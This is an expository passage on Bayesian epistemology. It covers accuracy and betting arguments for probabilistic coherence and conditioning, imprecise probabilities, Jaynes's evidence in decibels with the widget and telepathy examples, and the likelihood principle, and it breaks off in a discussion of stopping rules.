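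Later versions of the argument instead require the measure to be strictly proper, which means that anyone with credence p expects p to be more accurate than any other number. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with a credence of 0.6. On the squared measure, this credence has an expected error of 0.24, and moving to 0.65 would raise it to 0.2425. On the plain measure, the same move lowers the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47, and moving to 1 lowers it to 0.40. A person who cared about accuracy in that sense would therefore become certain without any new evidence. Predd and colleagues proved that under every continuous, strictly proper measure that adds up the errors on separate propositions, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is certain to be more accurate. They also proved that no alternative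 to a coherent set is at least as accurate in every case.

The proof covers many measures besides the Brier score, including the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Different measures can yield different replacements for the same incoherent credences, and a replacement that is sure to improve accuracy on one measure may reduce it on another. Someone might cite this as a reason to keep her incoherent credences, but it doesn't apply in the rain example, where (0.55, 0.45) also beats (0.7, 0.6) on the logarithmic score whether or not it rains. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) turns the theorem into a measure of how incoherent a person is, based on the distance to the nearest coherent credences.

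One objection to strict propriety is that it begs the question, because the calculation of expected error weights rain by p and no rain by 1 − p, as only a coherent person would. Joyce replied in 2009 that for any coherent credences, some evidence would make them the only reasonable ones to hold, such as evidence that they match the physical chances. A good measure of accuracy should not then lead people who hold them to expect other credences to be more accurate. This argument assumes only that coherent credences are sometimes right, which even an incoherent person can accept. It is less convincing when Joyce extends it to every coherent set of credences, because no evidence about chances could justify a credence of 0.7 in the proposition that there are no physical chances.

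### Accuracy against evidence

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different objection in 2012. Suppose the woman knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and her credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Any pair of credences certain to beat hers on the Brier score would require her to abandon the 0.7, the one credence her evidence supports. The obvious repair is to lower her credence in tails to 0.3, but her score would then be worse if the coin landed tails, at 0.98 instead of 0.65.

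In reply, Richard Pettigrew proposes comparing credences by their expected accuracy under the possible chances, instead of by their accuracy in each outcome. With a 0.7 chance of heads, her credences have an expected score of 0.51, the pair (0.55, 0.45) has 0.465, and (0.7, 0.3) has 0.42, the best available. This gives the right answer, but it assumes that rational people defer to known chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) notes that a full justification would have to explain why chances deserve such deference. Meacham doubts more generally that the goal of accuracy can support the rules about evidence as well as the rules of coherence.

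The accuracy argument also fails if a person's beliefs affect the facts. A mind reader might make X true for anyone with credences of exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, but arrange for everyone else to be badly wrong. Some coherent credences would be more accurate than these whether X is true or false, yet anyone who adopted them would end up less accurate. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the argument doesn't apply to such cases. This is a minor limitation, because things like tomorrow's weather don't depend on what anyone believes about them.

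### Changing one's mind

Conditioning needs its own defence because the axioms of probability constrain credences only at a single time, as Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967. A man who gives rain a probability of 0.2 on Monday and 0.9 on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, satisfies the axioms on both days.

David Lewis devised a betting argument for conditioning, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Take the earlier example in which rain has probability 0.2, clouds have probability 0.5, and rain implies clouds, so that P(rain|clouds) is 0.4. Suppose a man with these credences plans to move to 0.3, not 0.4, if he sees clouds. Before dawn, a bookmaker sells him three tickets at prices he thinks fair:

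- $1 if there are clouds and rain, for 20 cents
- 40 cents if there are no clouds, for 20 cents
- 10 cents if there are clouds, for 5 cents

He has paid 45 cents. If the morning is clear, he collects 40 cents and so loses 5. If it is cloudy, he collects 10 cents and sells the first ticket back to the bookmaker for 30 cents, which is now his price for a bet on rain, so he again loses 5 cents.

The bookmaker has to know the plan in advance. Bas van Fraassen observed that this strategy does not work against a man who has no plan and simply finds himself at 0.3 when the clouds appear. Being open to bets spread over time is also not always a sign of irrationality. Suppose someone knows she has just swallowed a drug that will convince her within the hour that she can fly. She should not now think it likely that she can fly, even if she supposes that she will soon be sure of it. Yet a bookmaker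 who knew all this could construct a similar set of bets against her. Her case seems to differ from that of the man who has a plan because she expects her reasoning to be impaired, whereas he is planning how to respond to evidence.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argued from accuracy instead. They considered a person who knows which propositions she might learn, exactly one of which is true, and asked which plan for responding she should expect to make her most accurate. In the weather example, clouds with rain have probability 0.2 and clouds without rain 0.3. If she plans to have credence x in rain after seeing clouds, cloudy mornings contribute

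0.2 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x²

to her expected squared error on the question of rain. This is 0.125 for x = 0.3 and falls to its minimum of 0.12 at x = 0.4, which is the old P(rain|clouds). The general proof works in the same way. Once she restricts attention to the cases where E is true, her old credences weight those cases in the same proportions as P(·|E) does, and under a strictly proper measure P(·|E) expects itself to be the most accurate.

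Someone who refuses to maximise expected value can reject this argument, but Ray Briggs and Pettigrew later gave one that does not rely on expected value. They added the inaccuracy of a person's present credences to the inaccuracy of the credences she plans to adopt, and showed that if the plan departs from conditioning, some other combination of credences and plan is certain to have a lower total inaccuracy. This does not show that the plan itself is at fault, since she could also remove the mismatch by changing her present credences.

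Both approaches support planning to condition, but a further argument has to explain why she should later carry out the plan. Both also assume that no two of the propositions she might learn can be true together. Suppose a forecaster announces "no snow" only on days when he expects rain. If she conditioned only on the absence of snow, she would ignore the evidence that he expects rain. She should condition on his announcement instead, and Jaynes's rule that the robot use everything it knows also requires this.

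### Evidence that settles nothing

Jeffrey's example of cloth seen by candlelight leaves the observer with no proposition to condition on. Suppose a man gave green, blue and violet probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 beforehand, and the glimpse changes them to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Jeffrey's rule keeps the probabilities conditional on each colour and averages them with the new weights:

P_new(A) = P_old(A|E₁) P_new(E₁) + … + P_old(A|Eₙ) P_new(Eₙ)

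Suppose the man thinks the cloth will sell tomorrow with probability 0.4 if it is green or blue and 0.8 if it is violet. The glimpse then lowers his probability of a sale from 0.56 to 0.42. If it had made him certain of one colour, the rule would reduce to ordinary conditioning. The rule is reasonable as long as he learned only about the colour from the glimpse. If he also saw a tear in the cloth, his probabilities of a sale given each colour should change as well.

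Brad Armendt extended the Lewis–Teller strategy to Jeffrey's rule, but the accuracy approach has trouble justifying it. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed that, among the credences that give the colours their new probabilities, the man should adopt those with the highest expected accuracy by his old credences. With the Brier score, this leads to a different rule, which adds and subtracts equal amounts where Jeffrey's multiplies. In the cloth example, the man starts with a probability of 0.32 that the cloth is violet and will sell, and 0.08 that it is violet and won't. To bring violet down to 0.05, the rule reduces both by the same amount until the smaller reaches zero, then reduces the larger to 0.05. The man ends up certain that the cloth will sell if it is violet, although he has learned nothing about the market for violet cloth. Ben Levinstein took the conflict with Jeffrey's rule as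 a reason to reject the Brier score. But Pettigrew has since shown that no additive, strictly proper measure of accuracy yields Jeffrey's rule by this method, so the fault probably lies in the method.

### Jaynes on coherence

These arguments fix the scale of belief, which Cox's theorem leaves open. If the juror who reasons with square roots used her degrees of belief, about 0.89 and 0.45, as betting prices, she would pay $1.34 for two bets that together guarantee her $1. Those numbers are also less accurate than they could be as estimates of truth values. Betting and accuracy rule out every scale but one because they tie the numbers to something outside the reasoner. Both arguments apply only to people who already have numerical degrees of belief, so they are no more effective than Cox's theorem against a juror who sorts explanations into "refuted", "open" and "proved".

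Like Cox's theorem, these arguments do not determine the prior. Suppose a woman in the middle of the Sahara gives rain tomorrow a credence of 0.99 and no rain a credence of 0.01. No set of bets she considers fair would guarantee her a loss, and no other credences are certain to be more accurate.

Jaynes knew the betting argument but chose not to base probability on it. Velupillai (2015), in *de Finetti's theory of probability and its Jaynesian critique*, describes Jaynes's reasons as aesthetic, strategic and pragmatic, and argues that they are misguided. On aesthetic grounds, Jaynes thought the hope of profit was too vulgar a foundation for logic. Joyce's argument, which appeared a few months after Jaynes's death, avoids that complaint because it doesn't involve money.

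The pragmatic reason was that rules might be coherent in de Finetti's sense but not consistent in Cox's, and would then give different answers to the same question. This worry is unfounded for finite problems, because coherent credences are exactly those that obey the rules of probability, and applying those rules in different ways cannot give different answers.

The strategic reason has more substance. Jaynes thought a theory based on betting preferences would have to study what particular people happen to believe, which he considered a job for psychologists. He treated decisions as a separate step. The robot first worked out the probabilities, and only afterward did someone supply the losses needed to choose an action.

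## Whether one number can express a state of knowledge

Cox's theorem assumes that a reasoner attaches a real number to every proposition. Jaynes gave an engineering reason for this assumption, which he called desideratum I. The robot has to store its plausibilities and revise them later, so each must correspond to some physical quantity, such as a voltage, a pulse duration or a binary code. He thought this "practically forced" the assumption on the designer, and said he could see no consistent theory without something equivalent to it.

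A machine can store two voltages for a proposition as easily as one, for instance a lower and an upper limit, so the need for storage doesn't settle whether one number can express a state of knowledge.

Jaynes also considered theories that only rank propositions, without numbers, and held that they end in the same place as his. This is nearly right if the robot can rank every pair. Suppose it ranks the possible winners of a five-ticket lottery as follows:

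- "4" above "1 or 3"
- "2 or 3" above "1 or 4"
- "1 or 5" above "3 or 4"
- "1, 3 or 4" above "2 or 5"

No probabilities fit these four comparisons. Each ticket appears as often on the left as on the right, so the probabilities of the left-hand sides would add up to the same total as those of the right-hand sides, but each left-hand side is supposed to be larger than its right-hand side. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that a complete ranking can contain all four comparisons and still meet every condition de Finetti had proposed for comparative probability. If the robot must also rank long sequences of fair coin tosses, as in Savage's theory, a complete ranking does determine the probabilities.

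### Propositions that resist ranking

The larger question is whether any two propositions can be compared in plausibility. If plausibilities are real numbers, two propositions must be equally plausible or one must be more plausible than the other. Halpern calls the real-number premise a strong assumption because it rules out incomparable beliefs. Keynes denied that all propositions can be compared this way. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he wrote, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

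*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many people couldn't say whether the next object is more likely to be toothpaste than a ball drawn from an urn of 50 red and 50 white balls is to be red. They don't find the two equally plausible either, because if they did, replacing one white ball with a red one would make them judge red more likely, and it doesn't.

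Jaynes could answer that this is a fact about people, and that a designer can make a robot rank everything. But the designer then has to decide where toothpaste goes in the ranking, with no relevant statistics and no obvious symmetry to use as a guide.

### Weight of evidence and Ellsberg's urn

Keynes also thought that a probability, even when it has a numerical value, leaves out how much evidence it rests on. He called this the weight of the argument. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way it adds weight. A probability of 1/2 for heads has much more weight after ten thousand tosses of the coin than before the first.

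In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a case in which people seem to care about weight when they choose. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. You choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | nothing | nothing |
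| 2 | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| 3 | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| 4 | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, each time taking the bet whose chances they know. No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences as choices of the more probable win. The first preference would require P(red) > P(black). The second would require P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red).

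Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who was himself inclined to make these choices, argued that they are a mistake. He suggested tossing a fair coin and betting on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever is in the urn, you win with probability 1/3, exactly as with red. So someone who would pay extra to bet on red is paying to avoid an uncertainty that a coin removes for free. The argument is good, but it works only for someone who judges the whole arrangement before the toss. Once the coin lands heads, she holds an ordinary bet on black and may dislike it as much as before.

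### Sets of probabilities and belief functions

One response is to represent a state of belief by a set of probability distributions. For Ellsberg's urn, the set could contain one distribution for each possible number of black balls. The probability of red is 1/3 in all of them, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The reasoner conditions every distribution on new evidence, and counts one proposition as more plausible than another only when it is more probable under every distribution.

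Choosing between bets with a set of probabilities, rather than a single one, requires a new rule. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a cautious rule that compares bets by their lowest expected value across the set. Bet 1 has an expected value of $33, while bet 2's could be zero. Bet 4's is $67, while bet 3's could be as low as $33. The rule therefore recommends the usual choices, bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 4 over bet 3.

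The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks why anyone's confidence in four degrees of global warming by 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001. This objection is minor, since one can round the number and still use it. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce make the stronger claim that unspecific evidence makes any precise number unreasonable. Elga, setting out their view, stresses that more computing power would not help. Joyce adds that the right response to symmetrically ambiguous evidence is to withhold precise probabilities rather than make them equal. This directly contradicts Jaynes, whose robot gives black and yellow 1/3 each because its information does not distinguish them.

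Shafer's belief functions, which build on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster, can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among the members. For the urn, they assign 1/3 to red and 2/3 to "black or yellow". The belief in a proposition is the total assigned to groups that entail it, so belief in "black or yellow" is 2/3. Belief in black and belief in yellow are both 0, because the evidence doesn't support either color individually.

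Dempster's rule for new evidence is harder to accept. If you learn only that the ball is not yellow, the rule transfers the whole 2/3 from "black or yellow" to black, which would be right if all 60 of those balls were black. If you learned that the ball was not black, the rule would give yellow 2/3. Conditioning each distribution in the set gives black a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3, which represents what you know more faithfully.

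### Equal probabilities that move differently

Jaynes agreed with Keynes that two probabilities of 1/2 can reflect very different states of knowledge. In a late chapter of his book, he said he could give a probability of 1/2 both to heads on the next toss of a penny and to the proposition that there was once life on Mars. Five tails in a row would not change his probability for heads, but one new fact about Mars might completely change his probability for life there.

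To represent the difference he introduced a family of propositions, A_p, one for each number p between 0 and 1. A_p means that the probability of A is p regardless of any other evidence E:

P(A|A_p E) = p

The robot spreads its probability over these propositions with some density f(p). Its probability for A is then the average of p, which is ∫ p f(p) dp.

Take two coins. The robot knows that the first is fair, so f is concentrated entirely at p = 1/2. It knows nothing about the bias of the second and gives every value of p the same density. The average is 1/2 for both. Now each coin lands heads five times. The first coin's probability of heads stays at 1/2, because the robot had already ruled out every other value. For the second, five heads have probability p⁵ if the bias is p, so Bayes' theorem makes the new density proportional to p⁵. The probability of another head is

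∫ p⁶ dp / ∫ p⁵ dp = (1/7) / (1/6) = 6/7

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The same calculation for r heads in n tosses gives (r + 1) / (n + 2), Laplace's rule of succession, which also produced the earlier figures for the sunrise.

The spread of f measures how easily the probability moves. If f has mean m and variance v, a single head raises the probability of the next head from m to m + v/m. For the fair coin, v = 0 and the probability stays at 1/2, while for the coin of unknown bias, v = 1/12 and the probability rises to 2/3. *The Ap distribution*, a post by criticalpoints on the forum LessWrong, adds a coin known to land the same way every time, though nobody knows which way. Here v = 1/4, and one head raises the probability from 1/2 to 1.

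Commenters on the post object that A_p is only the "unknown parameter" of any Bayesian textbook. They are right about coins, where A_p can mean that the coin's bias is p. But life on Mars has no bias, so it is hard to say what fact A_p would describe there. One commenter defends A_p as a way of compressing evidence, since the robot can discard its data and keep only the density, whose mean gives the probability and whose shape indicates how firmly to hold it. Yet the robot doesn't need A_p for this either, because its joint probabilities for A and each possible discovery on Mars already determine how much each discovery would change its probability for A. Jaynes's reply to Keynes succeeds with or without A_p, because the robot can assign a single number to a proposition and still know more about that proposition than the number expresses.

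The reply accounts for learning but not for choice. In Ellsberg's urn, any symmetrical distribution over the possible numbers of black balls gives black an average probability of 1/3. Only this average affects the expected gain from a single draw, so the robot is indifferent between bets 1 and 2 and between bets 3 and 4. If it can learn before betting, it even prefers the unknown odds. Suppose it may watch one toss of a coin and then bet on either side for the next. With a fair coin it wins half the time, but with a coin of unknown bias it can bet on the side it has just seen and win with probability 2/3.

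A Jaynesian can say that the usual choices are mistaken, or can keep the probabilities and change the rule for choosing. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed such a rule in 2005. Suppose the 60 balls are all black or all yellow, with equal probability. One version of their rule averages the square roots of the chances of winning, rather than the chances themselves, which penalises spread. Bet 1 then scores 0.58 against 0.41 for bet 2, and bet 4 scores 0.82 against 0.79 for bet 3, so a single probability distribution yields the usual preferences. Ellsberg's choices therefore conflict with precise probabilities only when these are combined with the rule of maximising expected gain. But the 2005 rule treats uncertainty about the urn differently from uncertainty about the draw, a distinction the product and sum rules do not make.

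### Dilation and inertia

Sets of probabilities have troubles of their own. Suppose a woman is about to toss a fair coin, and X is a proposition about which she knows so little that her probabilities for it run from 0 to 1. The toss has nothing to do with X. A friend who knows the truth about X watches the coin land out of her sight and tells her only whether "heads" and X match, meaning that both are true or both false. Every distribution in her set gives a match probability 1/2. In a distribution that gives X probability x, the probability of heads after news of a match is

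(x/2) / (1/2) = x

Her probability for heads was exactly 1/2 and now runs from 0 to 1. News of a mismatch gives 1 − x, which covers the same range. She therefore knows beforehand that either piece of news will widen her probability from 1/2 to the whole range, an effect called dilation. If she follows the cautious rule, she would pay 45 cents now for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, but would pay nothing for it after either piece of news. A reasoner with precise probabilities who maximises expected value never expects to lose by receiving free information before she chooses.

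Defenders answer that her loss of confidence is reasonable, because the news ties the coin to something she knows nothing about. Eva and Stern also show, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, that similar losses arise in a much broader class of theories. Dilation is therefore harder to avoid by changing theories, but it is still a problem for someone deciding whether to hear the news.

Inertia is the opposite problem. Consider priors for the coin of unknown bias that behave as if the reasoner had already seen h heads and t tails. After five more heads, the probability that the next toss lands heads is (h + 5) / (h + t + 5). The uniform prior has h = t = 1 and gives 6/7. A set containing every such prior also includes one with h = 1 and t = 1,000,000, which still gives almost zero. However many heads arrive, some prior in the set has a large enough t to keep the probability near zero, so the range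 never shrinks.

The obvious remedy is to exclude the stubborn priors. If h + t must equal 2, five heads narrow the range to between 5/7 and 1. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, replies in effect that such remedies conflict with the reason for using sets, which was to keep every distribution the evidence allows. If h + t must equal 20 instead, the same five heads leave a range of 1/5 to 1. Ignorance about a coin gives no reason to choose 2 over 20, so the defender of sets faces much the same problem as someone choosing a single prior.

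### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with sets is acceptable. Let H be "it will rain tomorrow". A woman who cares only about money knows that she will be offered two bets in quick succession, and that her opinion about H won't change in between:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

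Together the bets guarantee her $5, so refusing both is foolish. If she has a precise probability for H, at least one bet is always favourable, because bet A is favourable whenever P(H) is below 60% and bet B whenever it is above 40%. But if her probabilities run from 10% to 80%, a permissive rule makes each bet optional, so it allows her to refuse both.

Stricter rules cause other problems. She could bet according to the midpoint, 45%, but then she must value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and a precise price is as hard to justify as a precise probability. Refusing bet A might instead narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she accepts bet B, but by the same logic, putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. Finally, she might plan not to refuse both bets, or judge the two refusals as a sequence. Elga objects that once bet A is gone, bet B offers her the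 same money as if bet A had never been offered, so if she may refuse bet B in one case, she may refuse it in the other.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the cautious rule of maximising the lowest expected value, arguing that it does better than Elga's argument suggests if the woman looks ahead. On its own, bet A could have an expected value as low as −$5 and bet B as low as −$7.50, so she would refuse either. But if she has already accepted bet A, she will accept bet B too, because the two together guarantee her $5. Knowing this, she accepts bet A. Elga's objection about identical money doesn't apply, because holding bet A changes the value of bet B to her, much as owning a house changes the value of fire insurance. Under the cautious rule, however, she will still pay to avoid information in cases of dilation.

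Roberts (2013) replies differently in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treating imprecise belief as a case of vagueness, like baldness. However the woman's probability is made exact, she must accept at least one bet. Refusing both can therefore be definitely wrong, even if it is indefinite which refusal was the mistake. This explains why refusing both is wrong, but it gives her little help when only bet B is left.

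Even if Elga is right, his conclusion gives Jaynes only part of what he wanted, because Elga explicitly allows that rational people with the same evidence might have different precise probabilities. This limitation matters in a current debate over the argument that the effects of our actions are so uncertain that impartial altruism never favours one action over another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares its title with Elga's paper, dismisses the argument for relying on imprecise probabilities. Precise probabilities would let each altruist rank the options, but two altruists with the same evidence could still rank them in opposite orders.

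## Evidence and the dispute with frequentist statistics

A reasoner who gives each hypothesis a single number can measure what a piece of data is worth by how far it moves that number. Probability is an awkward scale for this purpose. It takes as much evidence to get from 0.999 to 0.9999 as from 0.5 to 0.91, although the first step looks tiny. Jaynes therefore switched to odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. If we write Bayes' theorem once for H and once for not-H, and divide one by the other, the probability of the data D cancels:

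O(H|DX) = O(H|X) × P(D|HX) / P(D|not-H, X)

Here O stands for odds and X for the background information. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well H and its denial predicted the data.

In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his book, Jaynes took logarithms so that the robot could add instead of multiply. He measured the evidence for H in decibels (dB), as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 dB, odds of 10 to 1 are 10 dB, odds of 1,000 to 1 are 30 dB, and doubling the odds adds about 3 dB. A new datum provides evidence equal to the change it makes in this total. Jaynes thought 1 dB, which takes a probability from 0.5 to about 0.56, was roughly the smallest change people can feel.

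### Eleven machines and a box of widgets

Jaynes's main example follows one by the statistician I. J. Good. Eleven machines fill boxes with widgets. Ten of them make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. Someone picks an unlabelled box, and the robot has to judge whether the bad machine filled it. The robot has no reason to favour any machine, so its prior probability for the bad one is 1/11, which is odds of 1 to 10, or −10 dB.

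A defective widget is twice as probable from the bad machine as from the others, so each one adds 10 log₁₀ 2, or about 3 dB. A good widget has probability 2/3 from the bad machine and 5/6 from the others, a ratio of 0.8, so it subtracts about 1 dB. If the box is large enough that removing a few widgets makes no difference, the evidence for the bad machine after b bad widgets and g good ones is

−10 + 3b − g

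Five bad widgets in the first twelve bring the total to −2 dB, or a probability of about 0.4. In a long test, the evidence keeps rising if more than about 24% of the widgets are bad and falling if fewer are. The designer still has to decide when the robot should stop testing. Jaynes suggested rejecting the box above 0 dB, accepting it below −13 dB and otherwise testing another widget, but stressed that such limits depend on the consequences of mistakes and the cost of further tests.

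Now suppose that the first fifty widgets are all bad. The formula gives +140 dB, so the robot is practically certain that it has a box in which one widget in three is bad. No human inspector would believe that. Jaynes compared the robot to a four-year-old who accepts whatever adults tell him, because its designer had told it that only two kinds of box existed. He repaired this by adding a third hypothesis, that a machine has broken down and makes 99% of its widgets defective, with a prior of one in a million (−60 dB). A run of bad widgets then changes the probabilities, in per cent, as follows:

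| Bad widgets in a row | 1/6 defective | 1/3 defective | 99% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 9 | <1 |
| 4 | 38 | 62 | <1 |
| 7 | 7 | 91 | 2 |
| 10 | <1 | 63 | 37 |
| 11 | <1 | 36 | 63 |
| 15 | <1 | <1 | 99 |

The early bad widgets support "1/3 defective" because its only serious rival is "1/6 defective". Later its serious rival is the breakdown hypothesis, which gives each bad widget a probability of 0.99 instead of 1/3. Each further bad widget then lowers the evidence for "1/3 defective" by 4.7 dB. With three or more hypotheses, how much a datum changes the evidence for one hypothesis therefore depends on how plausible the others are at the time.

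Jaynes left it to people to supply the extra hypothesis, because a robot that became suspicious on its own might refuse to believe news that was startling but true.

### Mrs Stewart's telepathy

Jaynes applied the same reasoning to an experiment in telepathy. In the 1940s the British researcher Samuel Soal tested a woman named Gloria Stewart, who tried to name which of five cards another person was looking at. She got 9,410 of 37,100 guesses right. Blind guessing would get 7,420 right on average, with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was almost 26 standard deviations above that average. The probability of getting exactly her score by chance is about 10⁻¹³⁹. The data favor the hypothesis that she had a 25.4% chance of success on each guess over pure chance by more than 1,300 dB.

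It looks as though anyone who gave telepathy a prior of even −1,000 dB should now be convinced. Jaynes was not, because chance was never the serious rival. Careless recording, unconscious signals and fraud would also produce too many hits. If some form of error or deception predicts the data as well as telepathy does, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the data leave their relative odds where they were:

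P(telepathy|D) / P(deception|D) = P(telepathy|X) / P(deception|X)

Huge odds against chance therefore make deception plausible, just as a run of bad widgets makes it plausible that the machine is broken. A reader who thought deception more likely than telepathy before the experiment should still think so afterwards, and more trials of the same kind will not change that. A better experiment would make deception harder, so that a high score would be improbable unless telepathy were real. In 1978 Betty Markwick reported that Soal had manipulated data in his experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton.

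This kind of scepticism can also lead people to reject a real discovery. Diaconis (1978), in a *Science* article on claims of extrasensory perception, wrote that scientists did not believe in meteorites before about 1800. When two Yale professors investigated a meteorite shower in Connecticut in 1807, Thomas Jefferson reportedly said he would sooner believe that the professors were lying. If he did, his reasoning had the same form as Jaynes's, and he went wrong because he gave falling stones too low a prior.

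### How the same data can drive people apart

Suppose one reader of Soal's report gives telepathy a prior probability of 1 in 100 and error or cheating 1 in 10,000. Another gives telepathy 1 in 10 billion and error or cheating 1 in 1,000. Both start out confident that Mrs Stewart will score at chance. Both then apply Bayes' theorem correctly to the report, but the first ends up 99% sure of telepathy, while the second gives it a probability of 1 in 10 million and is almost certain that someone made a mistake or cheated.

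In Jaynes's example, a television commentator announces that a common drug is unsafe. Two viewers each start with a 0.9 probability that the drug is safe, and both are sure that he would make this announcement if it were unsafe. The first viewer trusts him and puts the probability that he would call a safe drug unsafe at only 0.01. The second puts it at 0.99. After the announcement, the first viewer's probability that the drug is safe falls to 0.08, while the second's stays at 0.90. A third viewer might think the commentator more likely to call a drug unsafe when it is safe than when it isn't, and would then become more confident that the drug is safe.

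Opinions converge under the right conditions. Suppose two inspectors start with evidence of −10 dB and −40 dB for the hypothesis that a box came from the bad machine. They agree on how much evidence each widget provides, so they remain 30 dB apart. If the box is bad, the evidence rises by about 0.36 dB per widget on average. After 300 widgets, the inspectors can expect to be near +97 and +67 dB, and both are practically certain. In general, data eventually outweigh differences in priors if there are finitely many hypotheses, everyone gives the true one a positive prior probability, everyone agrees on the likelihoods, and the hypotheses predict different data. The last condition fails for the readers of Soal's report, because telepathy and deception predict the same scores.

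Joseph Doob proved a more general theorem in 1949, showing that under mild conditions Bayesians are certain that their beliefs will approach the truth. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved another, showing that two people who agree about which events have probability zero both expect their predictions to merge. But these results hold with probability 1 according to the reasoner's prior, so they guarantee nothing if that prior gives probability zero to the way the world really is.

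That exception matters in problems with infinitely many possibilities. Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 how a reasonable-looking prior can fail. In their example, a woman repeatedly measures a quantity with an instrument whose errors are symmetrical but otherwise of unknown shape. She chooses a bell-shaped prior for the quantity and, for the shape of the errors, a standard prior centred on the Cauchy distribution, a curve with very long tails. Her prior for the shape gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. Yet as long as no measurements repeat, her estimate behaves as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve, however clearly the data contradict it. For some error shapes, her estimates keep moving back and forth between two wrong values as the measurements accumulate, although the median of her measurements would approach the right one. Freedman had already proved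 in 1965 that failures are typical, in a topological sense, when an experiment has infinitely many possible outcomes.

Jaynes would have answered that real problems are finite, and that with finitely many outcomes a prior that does not exclude the truth will converge on it. That is correct, but it may not help the woman in practice. If her instrument reads to ten decimal places, measurements will rarely repeat, and she could go on believing the wrong values for longer than anyone will keep measuring. To avoid this, she has to check how her prior performs in repeated use, as frequentists recommend.

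### The likelihood principle

Bayes' theorem uses the data only through the likelihoods. Suppose two results D₁ and D₂ have likelihoods in a constant ratio, so that P(D₁|H) = c × P(D₂|H) for every hypothesis H. The constant c cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem, so D₁ and D₂ lead to the same posterior whatever the prior. The principle that results with proportional likelihoods have the same bearing on the hypotheses is called the likelihood principle.

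Frequentist methods violate the likelihood principle. In a textbook example, a researcher tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails, ending on a tail. If she had planned to toss twelve times, the probability of nine heads is 220 h⁹(1 − h)³, where h is the coin's chance of landing heads. If she had planned to stop at the third tail, the probability of needing twelve tosses is 55 h⁹(1 − h)³. The first probability is four times the second whatever the value of h, so her plan makes no difference to a Bayesian.

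It does make a difference to the p-value, which is the probability, if the coin is fair, of a result at least as extreme as the one she got. With twelve planned tosses, such results are nine or more heads:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 = 0.073

With the other plan, they are the cases in which the third tail takes twelve or more tosses, so that the first eleven contain at most two tails:

(1 + 11 + 55) / 2048 = 0.033

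At the usual 0.05 threshold, the same twelve tosses are significant evidence against a fair coin under one plan but not the other. Jeffreys had complained that such calculations can lead to rejecting a hypothesis because of results that never happened. A Bayesian can compare the fair coin with one biased towards heads, giving every chance of heads between 1/2 and 1 the same density. The likelihood ratio in favour of the biased coin is then only 2.7, or a little over 4 dB, under either plan.

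People who reject priors may still accept the likelihood principle. Zech (2001), in *Frequentist and Bayesian confidence intervals*, proposed that physicists base their error limits on the likelihood function alone. Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that even frequentists are committed to the principle. Frequentists agree that if a coin toss decides which of two instruments a scientist uses, only the instrument used should matter. Birnbaum applied this idea to a coin toss between the two plans for an experiment, and combined it with the rule that data can be reduced to a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses no information about the hypotheses. The philosopher Deborah Mayo replied in 2014 that his proof shifts between two descriptions of the experiment, one that includes the toss and one that leaves it out. Statisticians still disagree about the proof, but Bayesians don't need it, because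 the principle follows directly from Bayes' theorem.

### Stopping rules and severe tests

Frequentists care about the researcher's plan because some plans make misleading results likely. Suppose a researcher measures an effect that is really zero, and tests after each batch whether the average so far differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. If she stops as soon as it does, she has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" effect within five tests and about a 37% chance within a hundred. If she can keep testing indefinitely, she is certain to find one.

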